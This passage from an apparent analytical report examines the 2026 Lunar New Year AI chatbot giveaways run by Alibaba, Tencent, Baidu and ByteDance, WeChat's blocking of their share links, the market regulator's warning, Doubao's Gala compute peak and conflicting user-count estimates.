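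Alibaba also emphasized its older users. Wang reported that about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase of any kind through the Qwen app in the first six days. Huanqiu later reported that more than 4 million over-60s ordered through the app during the holiday, including people who had shopped online before. Those 4 million were about 3 percent of the roughly 140 million people who tried AI shopping, although over-60s make up more than a fifth of China's population.

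People who struggle with small buttons and crowded menus may well find it easier to order by voice. But the invitation rule gave younger relatives a reason to install the app on a grandparent's phone, since each new account earned them another voucher. Alibaba can see the age attached to an account but not who was using the phone. It is also unlikely to know what people have bought on rival sites, so a "first online purchase" may only mean the first one on Alibaba.

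## Cash and prize draws by Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance gave away cash, which, unlike Alibaba's vouchers, didn't require a purchase. Each company therefore made people do something with or for its chatbot to enter a draw or get extra chances.

### Tencent: links, tasks and group chats

To take part, people had to install or update Yuanbao (EyeShenzhen, 2026). From 1 February they could draw for cash red envelopes of up to 10,000 yuan and withdraw their winnings to WeChat. They earned more draws by sharing a link or completing a task with the chatbot. Pony Ma told staff that Tencent would give the money it saved on marketing directly to users, according to *春节红包大战,是互联网从流量博弈到AI智能生态的变革* (青山, 2026).

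The links worked much like WeChat's original red envelopes, with one person posting an envelope and several friends claiming money from it. Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign* gives Tencent's figures for the first 16 days. More than 34 million people claimed shared envelopes over 210 million times, or about six times each. Friends emptied 21 million of the envelopes. If nearly all the claims came from those, each emptied envelope had about ten shares.

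In a commentary for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, Ma (2026) described the message "XX sent you a cash red envelope" filling work, family and alumni groups on WeChat. Some groups removed members for spamming, and some people reportedly set up separate groups just to trade links. Members of these separate groups could collect money without asking the chatbot a question. WeChat blocked the links on 4 February, and Tencent switched to passwords.

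The tasks involved some AI. Users could ask Yuanbao to check a health rumour that an older relative had forwarded, or to estimate the calories in a New Year feast, Pekingnology reported. They could also make pictures from more than 400 templates, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*. The most popular template in every age group was "Money Full Bag". Other envelopes opened only after users completed a small challenge. Some challenges marked the Year of the Horse, such as thinking of a word containing "horse" or shouting "giddy-up" at the phone, while others were maths and physics problems. Users unlocked these envelopes more than 64 million times.

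Tencent also used the holiday to introduce Yuanbao Pai, a group chat inside the Yuanbao app. Pony Ma described a "pai" as a group that includes the AI as a member, according to *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition* (Cheng, 2026). Members can tag the AI to settle an argument or plan a trip. Tencent began the trial on 26 January because WeChat had launched its red envelopes on that date 12 years earlier, EyeShenzhen reported.

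The new feature seems to have played a small part in the giveaway. Tencent counted about 11 million surprise envelopes in Yuanbao Pai and 210 million claims on shared envelopes. Several people can claim from one envelope, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. Most of the sharing probably took place in existing WeChat groups.

### What Tencent's totals mean

By midnight on 17 February, users had made more than 3.6 billion draws on the main event page. Even if Tencent had paid out the whole 1 billion yuan there, the average draw would have been worth less than 0.28 yuan, or about four US cents.

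The top prizes were too rare to affect this much. The best known was the "Little Horse Card", worth 10,000 yuan. The first winner got one 44 seconds after the campaign opened. Tencent released another 100 cards on New Year's Eve, and users claimed them all within eight hours. If these were also worth 10,000 yuan each, they cost Tencent 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the budget.

Tencent's closing figures don't include the number of participants. The company reported 114 million monthly users for Yuanbao on 18 February. If all of them entered, they averaged about 32 draws and just under 9 yuan each, and if half did, both averages double. Either way, a typical participant got less from Tencent than from a single Alibaba voucher, and had to return to the app many times to get it.

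Users also completed more than 1 billion tasks in the app's Create section, or about nine per monthly user over 16 days. Pekingnology calls them AI tasks, and the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) calls them AI-generated items, but both numbers come from the same count. If each task earned one draw, about 2.6 billion draws, or more than 70 percent, came from other sources, such as shared links and any draws the app gave out daily. Tencent noticed that people stayed up until midnight for the new day's envelopes.

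Tencent reported on 6 February that image generation had risen 30-fold since the start of the month and that average daily time per user had risen by more than 80 percent. The 30-fold rise is plausible because Tencent was rewarding people for making images.

Tencent's claim about time is harder to accept. Wallstreetcn put average daily use at about 6.5 minutes per person over the three weeks from 2 February, roughly a third less than in January. It used data from QuestMobile, an outside firm that estimates app use. Tencent may have compared with a different period or counted only certain users, but if both figures describe all Yuanbao users, one is wrong. One would expect average use to fall when millions of people open an app mainly to collect a few cents.

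### Baidu: red envelopes inside a search app

Baidu's giveaway was half the size of Tencent's and ran much longer. It spread 500 million yuan over 46 days, from 26 January to 12 March, or about 11 million yuan a day, compared with about 59 million a day for Tencent.

People earned rewards by using Ernie features, such as searching with a photo or making a video. iTiger's *Red Packet Wars Ignite!* also describes a card-collecting game, but it reports the budget as 5 billion yuan, ten times the actual amount. Caixin Global reported that a person could win up to 10,000 yuan, while 青山 reported that the largest single envelope was 6,666 yuan. Both can be correct if one person could win several envelopes. Baidu said more than 1 million people took part on the first day.

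Baidu avoided the biggest obstacle that Tencent faced, which was getting people to download another app. Its users could open Ernie with a button in the middle of the Baidu app's bottom row (Cheng, 2026, *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*). Someone who searched for a New Year's Eve dinner recipe might also get an answer written by Ernie, and could then have Ernie phone an older relative with holiday greetings.

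### Why Ernie's user figures are so far apart

On 10 February Baidu announced that Ernie's monthly users had grown fourfold. The digest attached to Caixin Global's article presents this as growth since the giveaway began, which can't be right. Ernie had 202 million monthly users in December, according to Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). Quadrupling that would give 808 million, more than the entire Baidu app's 679 million.

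The original Chinese wording explains the mistake. *百度卡位AI入口 文心助手率先跑出四倍增速* (古雨, 2026), which reads much like a company announcement, reports that monthly users had risen fourfold *tongbi* "since the launch" of the campaign. *Tongbi* means "compared with the same period a year earlier", so the rise is measured from early 2025, not from the start of the giveaway. Baidu's 50-fold rise in image generation and 40-fold rise in video generation are also year-on-year figures.

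Baidu gave only the growth rate, without a total for either year. If Ernie still had about 202 million monthly users in February, the claim implies about 50 million a year earlier. Read strictly, the Chinese phrase means an increase of 400 percent, which would lower the earlier figure to about 40 million. The claim could therefore be true even if the giveaway brought in no users. The campaign was also only 16 days old on 10 February, so any count covering a full month included about two weeks from before it started.

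According to Wallstreetcn, QuestMobile's figures show that the standalone Ernie app peaked at 3.4 million weekly users, in the week of 9 to 15 February, and 826,000 daily users. The weekly peak was less than 2 percent of the 202 million users that Baidu reported for December, so the two sets of figures appear to describe different products.

Both figures can be true because they count different people over different periods. Ernie's monthly users include anyone who pressed the Ernie button in the Baidu app even once that month, while QuestMobile counts only users of the separate Ernie app. Nearly all of Ernie's users seem to have reached it through the Baidu app.

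The giveaway helped the small app a little. In its best week, the app had 55 percent more users than its average for the year so far, or about 1.2 million extra. The effect inside the main Baidu app is harder to see. QuestMobile found that the app's daily and weekly users had been falling since the start of the year, so the red envelopes didn't bring in enough people to reverse the decline. They may still have persuaded existing users to press the Ernie button. Baidu's results announcement of 26 February gave only the December total for Ernie, as is normal for a fourth-quarter report, so it included no figure to support the fourfold claim.

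### ByteDance: three days of cash, then the Gala

ByteDance started last, on 13 February. Users entered a draw for cash they could withdraw by making something with the AI on the Doubao app's New Year page, such as a greeting, a portrait or a short video. Most people who posted about the draw had won between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, often 1.66 or 1.88, because six and eight are lucky numbers in China. The top prize was 8,888 yuan, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*.

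Morgan Stanley's estimate of 1.5 billion yuan for prizes left out the cash, but these amounts give a rough idea of it. If 100 million people had each won 1.88 yuan, ByteDance would have paid out 188 million yuan. The total could be several times larger, since people could presumably enter more than once and there was more cash on New Year's Eve. But unless large wins were much more common than users reported, the cash probably cost less than the prizes.

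The main event was the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February. ByteDance's cloud-computing business, Volcano Engine, was the show's exclusive AI cloud partner. According to 青山, ByteDance won the deal with the highest offer. During the broadcast, Doubao held three rounds of draws for more cash and over 100,000 prizes.

Doubao was part of both the show and the advertising around it. It used speech recognition to translate lyrics live, and the hosts repeatedly encouraged viewers to open the app and make a greeting or a profile picture. Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's new video model, produced some of the stage visuals.

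Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* reports that about a month before the show, the directors asked Volcano Engine to animate an ink painting of several horses in the style of the modern master Xu Beihong. Seedance was then only about 30 percent of the way through its training and had seen few ink paintings. The engineers first made still frames, then had the model fill in the movement between them. At the busiest point they produced a hundred or more versions a week. They also had to increase the resolution of the model's video, which was far below the 8K the broadcaster required.

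ByteDance's rivals partnered with regional New Year galas, which had smaller audiences than the national show, whose viewership passed 400 million at its peak by official figures. Alibaba's Qwen sponsored the galas of Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, where it appeared as an "AI actor", ordering takeaway in one sketch and helping a magician in another act. Baidu became the chief AI partner of Beijing's gala.

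### What ByteDance counted on New Year's Eve

ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions on New Year's Eve. Pekingnology and Cheng give this figure for the whole day, while IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* gives it for the broadcast alone, which lasted almost five hours. It is safer to assume that the figure covers the whole day.

It is also unclear what counted as an interaction. Users made more than 50 million avatars and over 100 million greetings, which together account for only about 8 percent of the total. The rest presumably included questions about the show, since Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* describes on-screen prompts to ask Doubao about the lyrics and performances. Conversations unrelated to the Gala and entries in the draws may also have counted. QuestMobile estimated 144.5 million daily users for Doubao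 on 16 February, which would mean about 13 interactions each. A user could easily reach that number by asking for a greeting and changing the wording a few times.

The 1.9 billion figure is small compared with earlier red envelope games. WeChat recorded 11 billion shakes in 2015, and Douyin handled 70.3 billion red envelope interactions at the 2021 Gala, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*. But generating a greeting or a picture takes far more computing than processing a phone shake.

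### What 63.3 billion tokens a minute means

ByteDance reported that Doubao's model processed 63.3 billion tokens in its busiest minute. That total includes both users' messages and the model's replies. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often one or two Chinese characters or part of an English word. The peak rate was just over a billion tokens a second, equivalent to about 5,000 long novels of 200,000 tokens each.

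The peak came when a host invited viewers to join the second round of draws. The AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) gives the time as 9:46 pm, but it gives the date as 9 February, a week before the show.

Pekingnology described the peak as a little over ten times OpenAI's average API throughput, meaning the traffic from businesses and developers that use OpenAI's models in their own software. This comparison favors ByteDance because it uses ByteDance's busiest minute but OpenAI's average minute, and it excludes traffic from ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot.

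ByteDance's own normal traffic is a better comparison. EqualOcean reported that the Doubao models were handling an average of 63 trillion tokens a day around the time ByteDance announced the Gala deal, which works out to about 44 billion a minute.

| Traffic | Tokens a day | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao models, average before the Gala | 63 trillion | 44 billion |
| Doubao models, busiest minute on 16 February | not applicable | 63.3 billion |
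| Doubao models, average in early April | over 120 trillion | over 83 billion |
| All models in China, average at the end of 2025 | 100 trillion | 69 billion |

The April figure comes from *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (Cheng, 2026), and the national figure comes from officials quoted by the Fujian provincial government (2026).

The reports describe the 63.3 billion tokens as the model's peak throughput, which suggests that the figure covers all the models' traffic. In that case, the busiest minute of the Gala was only about 45 percent above an average minute a few weeks earlier, and by April an average minute was busier than the Gala's peak. If ByteDance instead counted only the traffic that the show generated, that traffic would have more than doubled the usual load.

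### Why such a peak is hard to serve

A moderate rise in token use can still cause trouble if it happens within seconds. Office workers send chatbot requests at different times of day, but when a television host tells hundreds of millions of people to pick up their phones, many of them send a request at once.

Companies had years of practice at handling such moments for red envelopes. They can decide the amounts in advance, so when someone taps, an ordinary server only has to hand over the next amount and record who got it. A language model can't write a personal greeting until it has been told who the greeting is for. It then generates the text one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation. Generating a picture takes even more computation.

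Cheng reported a Volcano Engine executive as saying that a red envelope request needs less than a ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a trillion operations per second), while an AI picture needs roughly ten TOPS. On those figures, the picture needs at least 100,000 times as much computing speed. The article describes the gap as "millions of times", which is possible but would require a red envelope figure well below a ten-thousandth of a TOPS. The comparison is only a rough guide because TOPS measures speed rather than total work.

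AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive and often scarce, and the number a company needs depends heavily on when requests arrive. Suppose one GPU takes five seconds to make an avatar. Making 50 million avatars at an even pace over a five-hour show would require about 14,000 GPUs. If a tenth of the requests arrived in the minute after a host's invitation and had to be completed within that minute, the company would need more than 400,000. Spreading those same requests over ten minutes would reduce that to about 42,000.

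This is why a company might put users in a queue or give them simpler pictures at busy moments. Otherwise, it has to pay for chips that it will barely use the next day. SNOW, a South Korean maker of photo apps, had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Its old system needed about twice the usual capacity to handle peaks, according to CNCF's *Scaling GenAI for 200M users*.

ByteDance was better placed than most companies to handle a surge in demand. Volcano Engine already ran models for a large number of business customers, and many of their offices would have been closed on New Year's Eve, leaving chips free. Tencent also worried about capacity before its own campaign, and Pony Ma asked whether the Yuanbao team had enough GPUs in reserve, 青山 reported. Tencent's draws ran for more than two weeks, so it could expect a rush at midnight, but not one as large as a television host's invitation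 could cause.

### What each campaign asked people to do

| | Tencent | Baidu | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 to 17 February | 26 January to 12 March | 13 to 16 February |
| App needed | Yuanbao | Baidu search or Ernie | Doubao |
| Main request | Forward a link or complete an AI task | Try an Ernie feature | Make a greeting or picture, or join a draw during the Gala |
| Largest cash prize | 10,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan | 8,888 yuan |

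Forwarded links could spread Yuanbao just as invitations spread the Qwen app, but the same kind of link could have promoted a game or a bank. Forwarding took advantage of people's friendships and annoyed anyone who didn't want the money. It also gave people no reason to think that Yuanbao was a better chatbot than Doubao. Tencent's AI tasks were meant to fix that, but a user who wants another draw will choose the quickest task, and picking a picture template takes less thought than asking a real question.

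Baidu set users the easiest task, since people who were already searching only had to press one more button. This is probably why the campaign drew so little attention. People who tried photo search for a red envelope at least learned that the feature exists. But they had come to Baidu to search, and could go back to searching as soon as they had their money.

Viewers had to open ByteDance's app during the show to enter its draw, but they didn't have to recruit anyone. This took little effort for people who were already watching, and the hosts encouraged them to do it. ByteDance's tasks also suited the evening better than most of Tencent's. On New Year's Eve, people in China send greetings to relatives, colleagues and old classmates, and many run out of things to say. A chatbot that writes the greetings saves them some trouble even if they win nothing.

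## Blocked links and the regulator's warning

On the fourth day of Tencent's giveaway, the company's own messaging app, WeChat, stopped the red envelope links from opening, which made the campaigns harder to spread. Nine days later, China's market regulator summoned all four companies running giveaways, along with some of their competitors in shopping and food delivery. Its warning had little visible effect.

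### What WeChat blocked

At 10:26 am on 4 February, the first day people could withdraw their Yuanbao winnings, WeChat announced that users had complained about the campaign. It said Yuanbao was using tasks and red envelopes to get people to post links in group chats repeatedly, which disturbed other users. Less than 20 minutes later, the Yuanbao team replied on the social network Xiaohongshu that it was urgently changing how sharing worked, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026).

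WeChat cited its rules on links to outside web pages and apps. The rules forbid "induced sharing", or rewarding people for passing a link on. Yuanbao gave users one extra draw for each person who claimed money through their link, up to 30. Huang (2026) reported in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* that after the block, anyone who tapped a link saw a warning about induced sharing and had to copy the address into a web browser to get the money.

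Two days earlier, Tencent had apparently taken the opposite view. In an internal letter that the news site The Paper reported on 2 February, staff called the campaign "fundamentally different" from the marketing that WeChat wanted to stop, because anyone could open a basic envelope without completing a task. (刺猬公社 treated the letter as unconfirmed.) People who received the links did not have to complete a task, but the senders who were filling the groups with them earned a draw for every friend who claimed.

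WeChat also blocked links for Baidu's Ernie on 4 February, according to a headline in DoNews' *元宝*. It blocked the Qwen app's links almost as soon as Alibaba's vouchers went live on 6 February. Caixin Global published its report on the launch at 3:16 the next morning, and the attached AI-generated digest already mentions the block.

On 9 February WeChat went further and put a fraud warning on a Qwen "mini program", a small app that runs inside WeChat. The main button was labelled "Stop Access". Users who chose to continue had to scroll to the bottom of a page about fraudulent health courses, according to GMT8 Press' *Thousand Questions Toolbox mini program is restricted by WeChat* (2026). The program was a productivity assistant, so the health warning was probably a stock page.

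### How a password replaced the link

WeChat opens web links in its own browser, so it can block a link by refusing to load the page. It can't block a text password this way because there is no page to load. Yuanbao users now copied a string of text from the app and pasted it into a WeChat chat, as 古雨 described. The recipient would normally copy the text and open Yuanbao, which would recognise it and show the envelope. Alipay had used a similar trick to get around WeChat's block in 2015.

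The password took more effort than a link, especially for people who didn't have Yuanbao and now had to find it in an app store. 古雨 wrote that the change completely broke the chain of invitations, while Pekingnology wrote that the setback "did not last". Tencent reported 210 million claims on shared envelopes but didn't separate those made before the block from those made after it, so the figure doesn't show which account is right.

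App store rankings suggest that "completely" is too strong. Yuanbao was still among the top four free iPhone apps in China on 17 February, according to the digest attached to Caixin Global's report on the subsidies. People were evidently still installing it almost two weeks after the block, though some may have come through advertising rather than a friend's password.

### Spam control or gatekeeping

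Tencent's head of public relations, Zhang Jun, defended the block, saying it put users first and treated everyone alike. He added a cartoon with a caption about going so mad that you even hit yourself.

There is good evidence for his account. WeChat acted against Tencent's own campaign before it acted against Alibaba's, and the complaints about spam were real. WeChat and Yuanbao also belong to different business groups within Tencent, so WeChat's managers had their own product to protect. Huang argued that WeChat would have lost its credibility in policing everyone else's links if it had made an exception for Yuanbao. WeChat had already applied the rules to two companies part-owned by Tencent, flagging the ride-hailing company Didi and the retailer JD.com, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent's WeChat blocks learning apps from incentivising users to spam*.

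The timing looks worse for WeChat, because Yuanbao's links worked for more than three days and Qwen's for less than one. But Baidu, also a rival, had been running its campaign for nine days when WeChat blocked its links. And after enforcing the rule against Yuanbao, WeChat could hardly have let Alibaba break it for three days just to treat the two equally.

The rules are better evidence that WeChat was acting as a gatekeeper. When WeChat tightened them in 2019, it also banned external links to services similar to its own features, according to Chen's *New WeChat regulation on incentivized sharing and external links*. That ban protects WeChat from competition, whether or not anyone is sending spam. The rules also don't apply to WeChat's own red envelopes, because those aren't external links, even though they spread through the same kind of group chats in 2014.

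WeChat had used its power against rivals before. It blocked Alipay's red envelopes in 2015, and in February 2019 it criticised several ByteDance apps and NetEase's music service for rewarding users who shared links. In 2021 Tencent promised to let users open more outside links in one-to-one chats if the links met government and other requirements, according to Moomoo's *China's Tencent Says It Will Make It Easier to Share Links*. Under those conditions, WeChat could still apply its rule on induced sharing.

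古雨 explained it differently, saying that WeChat's creator, Zhang Xiaolong, wouldn't let any outside AI app exploit WeChat's network of contacts, even one from Tencent. Later events fit this well. In April Yuanbao, which WeChat had treated much like a rival while it was a separate app, returned as a contact inside WeChat that helped people with red envelope covers. By early June Tencent was reportedly finishing tests of an AI agent built into WeChat, which would order and pay through mini programs. Alibaba could hardly expect WeChat to build in Qwen the same way.

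All three campaigns apparently rewarded sharing, so WeChat had grounds for blocking each of them. The fairness problem is that Tencent enforced the rule while competing for the same users, and that the rule was loose enough for people at the company to reach opposite conclusions about Yuanbao within two days.

Tencent isn't the only company that keeps other firms' AI out of its apps. In October 2026, 151 apps barred ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant from operating them for users. They included Tencent's WeChat, the chatbot DeepSeek, Alibaba's Taobao and its affiliate's Alipay, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*.

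### The meeting on 13 February

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) met the companies on Friday 13 February. It published its statement the next day, so some reports date the summons to 14 February. The seven platforms, run by six companies, were Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, the delivery company Meituan and Alibaba's fast-delivery service, Taobao Instant Commerce.

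SAMR told the companies to obey four laws, on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce (Cheng, 2026, *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*). It also told them to take responsibility for overseeing their promotions and to curb "involution" (Bao, 2026, *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition*). Involution (*neijuan*) is the Chinese term for competition in which everyone spends more and more and nobody gets ahead.

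The Anti-Monopoly Law wasn't one of the four. Much of it deals with agreements between competitors, mergers, and abuse of a dominant position. A company can comply with it and still break the unfair competition law by disrupting the market or harming other businesses or consumers, according to Slaughter and May's *中国反垄断法发展动态* (2026). The unfair competition law therefore suited the giveaways better, since Alibaba and Tencent were trying to catch up with Doubao and could hardly be said to dominate the chatbot market.

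SAMR published antitrust guidelines at about the same time. They identify eight risky practices, including selling below cost and forcing merchants to deal with only one platform, according to Caixin Global's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms' Monopolistic Practices* (2026). The official text, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, describes its purpose as helping platforms comply with existing law, so the guidelines are advice and don't create new offences.

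### Was the warning about AI?

In the statement that Cheng and Bao reported, SAMR spoke about promotions and competition in general. Bao's account of the meeting doesn't mention chatbots, AI or red envelopes. The law firm CMS first wrote in its *China regulatory update* (2026) that the meeting "may have been related" to AI "red envelope" promotions, but later treated the connection as a fact. The digest attached to Caixin Global's article makes the same connection. Neither cites anything the regulator said about AI.

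The choice of companies is a better clue to SAMR's concerns. SAMR had held two similar meetings in 2025, both about food delivery and both with JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Instant Commerce). In February it added Alibaba itself, Tencent, Baidu and Douyin. Tencent and Baidu had no big delivery business, but all four added companies were running chatbot giveaways. SAMR therefore probably had the giveaways in mind, along with the older price war in food delivery. Alibaba's vouchers were part of both, since they paid for tea delivered by its own service.

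Whether or not the warning was about the giveaways, the companies continued them. Alibaba brought its vouchers back on 14 February, the day after the meeting. ByteDance held its prize draws at the Gala on 16 February, and Tencent and Baidu kept to their planned dates.

### The campaign against price wars

The government had been trying to restrain the delivery companies for most of a year. SAMR first summoned them in May 2025 and told them to protect consumers and riders. In early July Alibaba's delivery service started its 50-billion-yuan subsidy programme, which included weekly coupons worth 188 yuan, and Meituan matched it. TechNode's *Ele.me, Meituan, JD.com summoned for talks by Chinese authorities* (2025) reported that SAMR summoned the three companies again on 18 July and asked for "rational competition". In September SAMR said it was watching for subsidies that distorted prices.

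According to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures platforms to end the food delivery price war* (2026), these warnings had no effect, and the matter went up to an antitrust committee of several ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet. On 25 March 2026 the state-run newspaper Economic Daily was still calling for an end to the price war, complaining that restaurants were "losing money to gain attention" and that this was holding back the recovery in consumer spending.

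A restaurant that has to join every discount earns less on each meal, and customers who get used to paying half price may stop buying at full price. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) reported that subsidy wars had squeezed small merchants and led to consumer complaints.

### Arguments for and against the subsidies

The simplest argument for the giveaways is that they let people try something new at no cost. Someone who has never used a chatbot can't easily tell whether it's worth the trouble, and a free cup of tea makes up for ten wasted minutes if it isn't. Asia Society's analysts called the holiday a "rare chance" to get AI adopted on a large scale. Caixin Global reported that the companies were trying to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, who had been slower to take up new technology. According to the digest attached to that article, 49 percent of Yuanbao's red envelope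 participants were in third-tier cities or smaller places. As with Alibaba's rural orders, some of them were probably city workers home for the holiday, but they could show their parents how to use the app.

Subsidies can also help competition. Doubao was well ahead before the holiday, and without the giveaways Alibaba and Tencent would have had fewer ways to persuade Doubao's users to try their chatbots.

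Only very rich companies can compete like this. On 17 February the top four free iPhone apps in China were Yuanbao, Doubao, Qwen and Ant Afu, a medical chatbot from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which was also offering new users cash. A startup with a better chatbot but without a billion yuan to spend would have found it hard to get noticed that week. Startups can still find users, though. Pekingnology pointed out that DeepSeek had more than 100 million monthly users around the holiday, with far smaller resources than the big four.

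If SAMR wanted to limit the harm to merchants, it had more reason to worry about Alibaba's vouchers than about Tencent's and Baidu's cash. Unlike the cash, the vouchers gave people a particular reason to crowd into tea shops, and they may also have drawn customers away from shops that weren't part of the offer. A week or two of free tea was minor compared with a year of subsidised delivery, but many of the same shops had to deal with both.

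### Enforcement after the holiday

SAMR doesn't appear to have punished anyone for the chatbot giveaways, at least in the first half of 2026. CMS's summary of enforcement up to late April lists the February meeting but no resulting penalty.

Officials continued to press the platforms on other matters. On 23 March, authorities in Beijing summoned 12 of them, including JD.com and the travel company Trip.com, over competition that allegedly hurt merchants and consumers, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

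SAMR imposed the largest penalty on 17 April, when it took 3.597 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income from seven platforms. Alibaba's share was 630 million yuan, more than Baidu's New Year budget. The platforms had failed to check the licences of food sellers, many of them cake shops, according to Wallstreetcn's *7 Platforms Fined Nearly 3.6 Billion Yuan* (2026). The penalty was unrelated to AI. A missing licence is much easier to prove than an excessive subsidy, which may be why SAMR issued fines over licences but called meetings about subsidies.

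In June Beijing's market regulator found a problem with subsidies that was easier to check. It called in Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu before a midyear shopping festival and criticised "billion-yuan subsidy" campaigns that had spent less than advertised, according to South China Morning Post's *618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price war tactics*. The New Year budgets could be compared with actual spending in the same way. Alibaba spent more than it advertised if Wu Jia was right that spending had gone well past 3 billion yuan, but Tencent and Baidu announced their budgets without publishing a full account of what they paid out.

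## How the users were counted

Nobody appears to have documented the source of the figure of 203 million monthly users for the Qwen app. The month it covers, the definition of a user and the earlier figure it supposedly jumped from are also unknown. Other counts for the app range from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, which rules out some possible sources.

### Where the 203 million could have come from

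The 202 million that Baidu reported for Ernie in December counted people who pressed a button inside a search app, and is easy to confuse with this figure.

Alibaba is an unlikely source for the total of 203 million. By mid-January it claimed more than 100 million monthly users, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App's CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders* repeats that figure. For February, Alibaba Cloud gave a figure of more than 300 million "across all platforms", without listing the platforms. The 203 million total matches neither figure, though Alibaba could have briefly used it for a date in between.

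*AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives different numbers for the same months from the tracking firm Xsignal, whose user count rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million. The count passed 200 million again in June, so the 203 million could be a summer figure with little connection to the giveaway.

QuestMobile put the app at 166 million users in March, which leaves February as a possibility. Wallstreetcn gives the app's weekly counts for the three weeks from 2 February as 134 million, 165 million and 127 million. A month can't have fewer users than its busiest week, so QuestMobile's February total must have been at least 165 million. The three weekly counts add up to 426 million. If only 203 million people used the app that month, they used it in at least two of the three weeks on average, which seems high for users attracted by a free tea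 giveaway.

AICPB, a website that ranks AI products by use, is perhaps the most likely source of the 203 million figure. It publishes monthly counts for Qwen, and Webull's *Alibaba's New AI App Qwen Becomes One Of Fastest-Growing Globally* includes its count of 18.34 million for November 2025. AICPB's daily counts for February stayed below 10 million before the giveaway and never went above 30 million afterwards. They add up to at most about 740 million daily visits over the month, or an average of 3.6 days for each of 203 million people. That average is believable, but it doesn't prove that AICPB published the figure.

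| Period | Monthly users of Qwen | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18.3 million | AICPB |
| 10 December 2025 | over 30 million | Alibaba |
| Mid-December 2025 | 40 million | Xsignal |
| January 2026 | 72 million | Xsignal |
| Mid-January 2026 | over 100 million | Alibaba |
| February 2026 | 322 million | Xsignal |
| February 2026 | over 300 million | Alibaba |
| February 2026 | at least 165 million | implied by QuestMobile's weekly counts |
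| March 2026 | 166 million | QuestMobile |
| March 2026 | 170 to 190 million | Xsignal |
| Unknown | 203 million | unknown |

陳韋廷 (2025) reported for the financial news site cnyes that Alibaba's December figure covered the app, the website and the PC version together. Caixin Global was probably still using that figure in late January when it wrote "just over 30 million". *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (KrASIA, 2025) gives Xsignal's figure of 40 million.

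A growth rate is meaningful only if both numbers come from the same firm and use the same definition. The size of the increase to 203 million is unknown without a starting figure. The total is double Alibaba's 100 million and nearly triple Xsignal's 72 million. Xsignal's own two figures show the app growing to about four and a half times its January size. *The AI search index has reached a new high* (2026), from the app store tracking firm DianDian, reports that Qwen's user activity rose by only 59 percent in February.

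### Two versions of the daily peaks

QuestMobile's and AICPB's figures differ even more for daily use. Reuters reporters Pan and Goh published AICPB's figures on 25 February. Most of QuestMobile's figures became public through summaries of the Morgan Stanley report.

| Chatbot | QuestMobile, before | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | about 25 million | over 100 million (16 February) |
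| Qwen app | 7 or 17 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 20 million | 50 million (16 February) |

Whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second depends on which firm's user counts are used. KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce* used AICPB's peak figures, placed Qwen behind Yuanbao and concluded that the holiday surge was no "definitive market reshuffle". Morgan Stanley used QuestMobile's peak figures and ranked Qwen well ahead of Yuanbao. By QuestMobile's count, Qwen came within about 5 million users of Doubao on 7 February, when Doubao had 78.7 million, according to the digest attached to Caixin Global's article.

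Alibaba's order figures fit QuestMobile's version better. Wallstreetcn reports that about 14.8 million Qwen users took part in the giveaway on 6 February, and 19.7 million the next day. Those numbers are close to Alibaba's order counts of 15 million on the first day and an average of 21 million a day over the next five, although the bank may have based its participant numbers partly on Alibaba's announcements.

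AICPB's figures imply much more activity per user than QuestMobile's. If Qwen never had more than 30 million users in a day, they placed at least seven orders for every ten people who opened the app, during a week when it was turning many orders away. Alibaba also counted 4.1 billion "Qwen, help me" requests in the first six days, which works out to at least 23 a day per user on AICPB's figures and at least nine on QuestMobile's. Unless Alibaba greatly exaggerated its counts of both orders and requests, AICPB's figure for Qwen's peak daily users looks too low.

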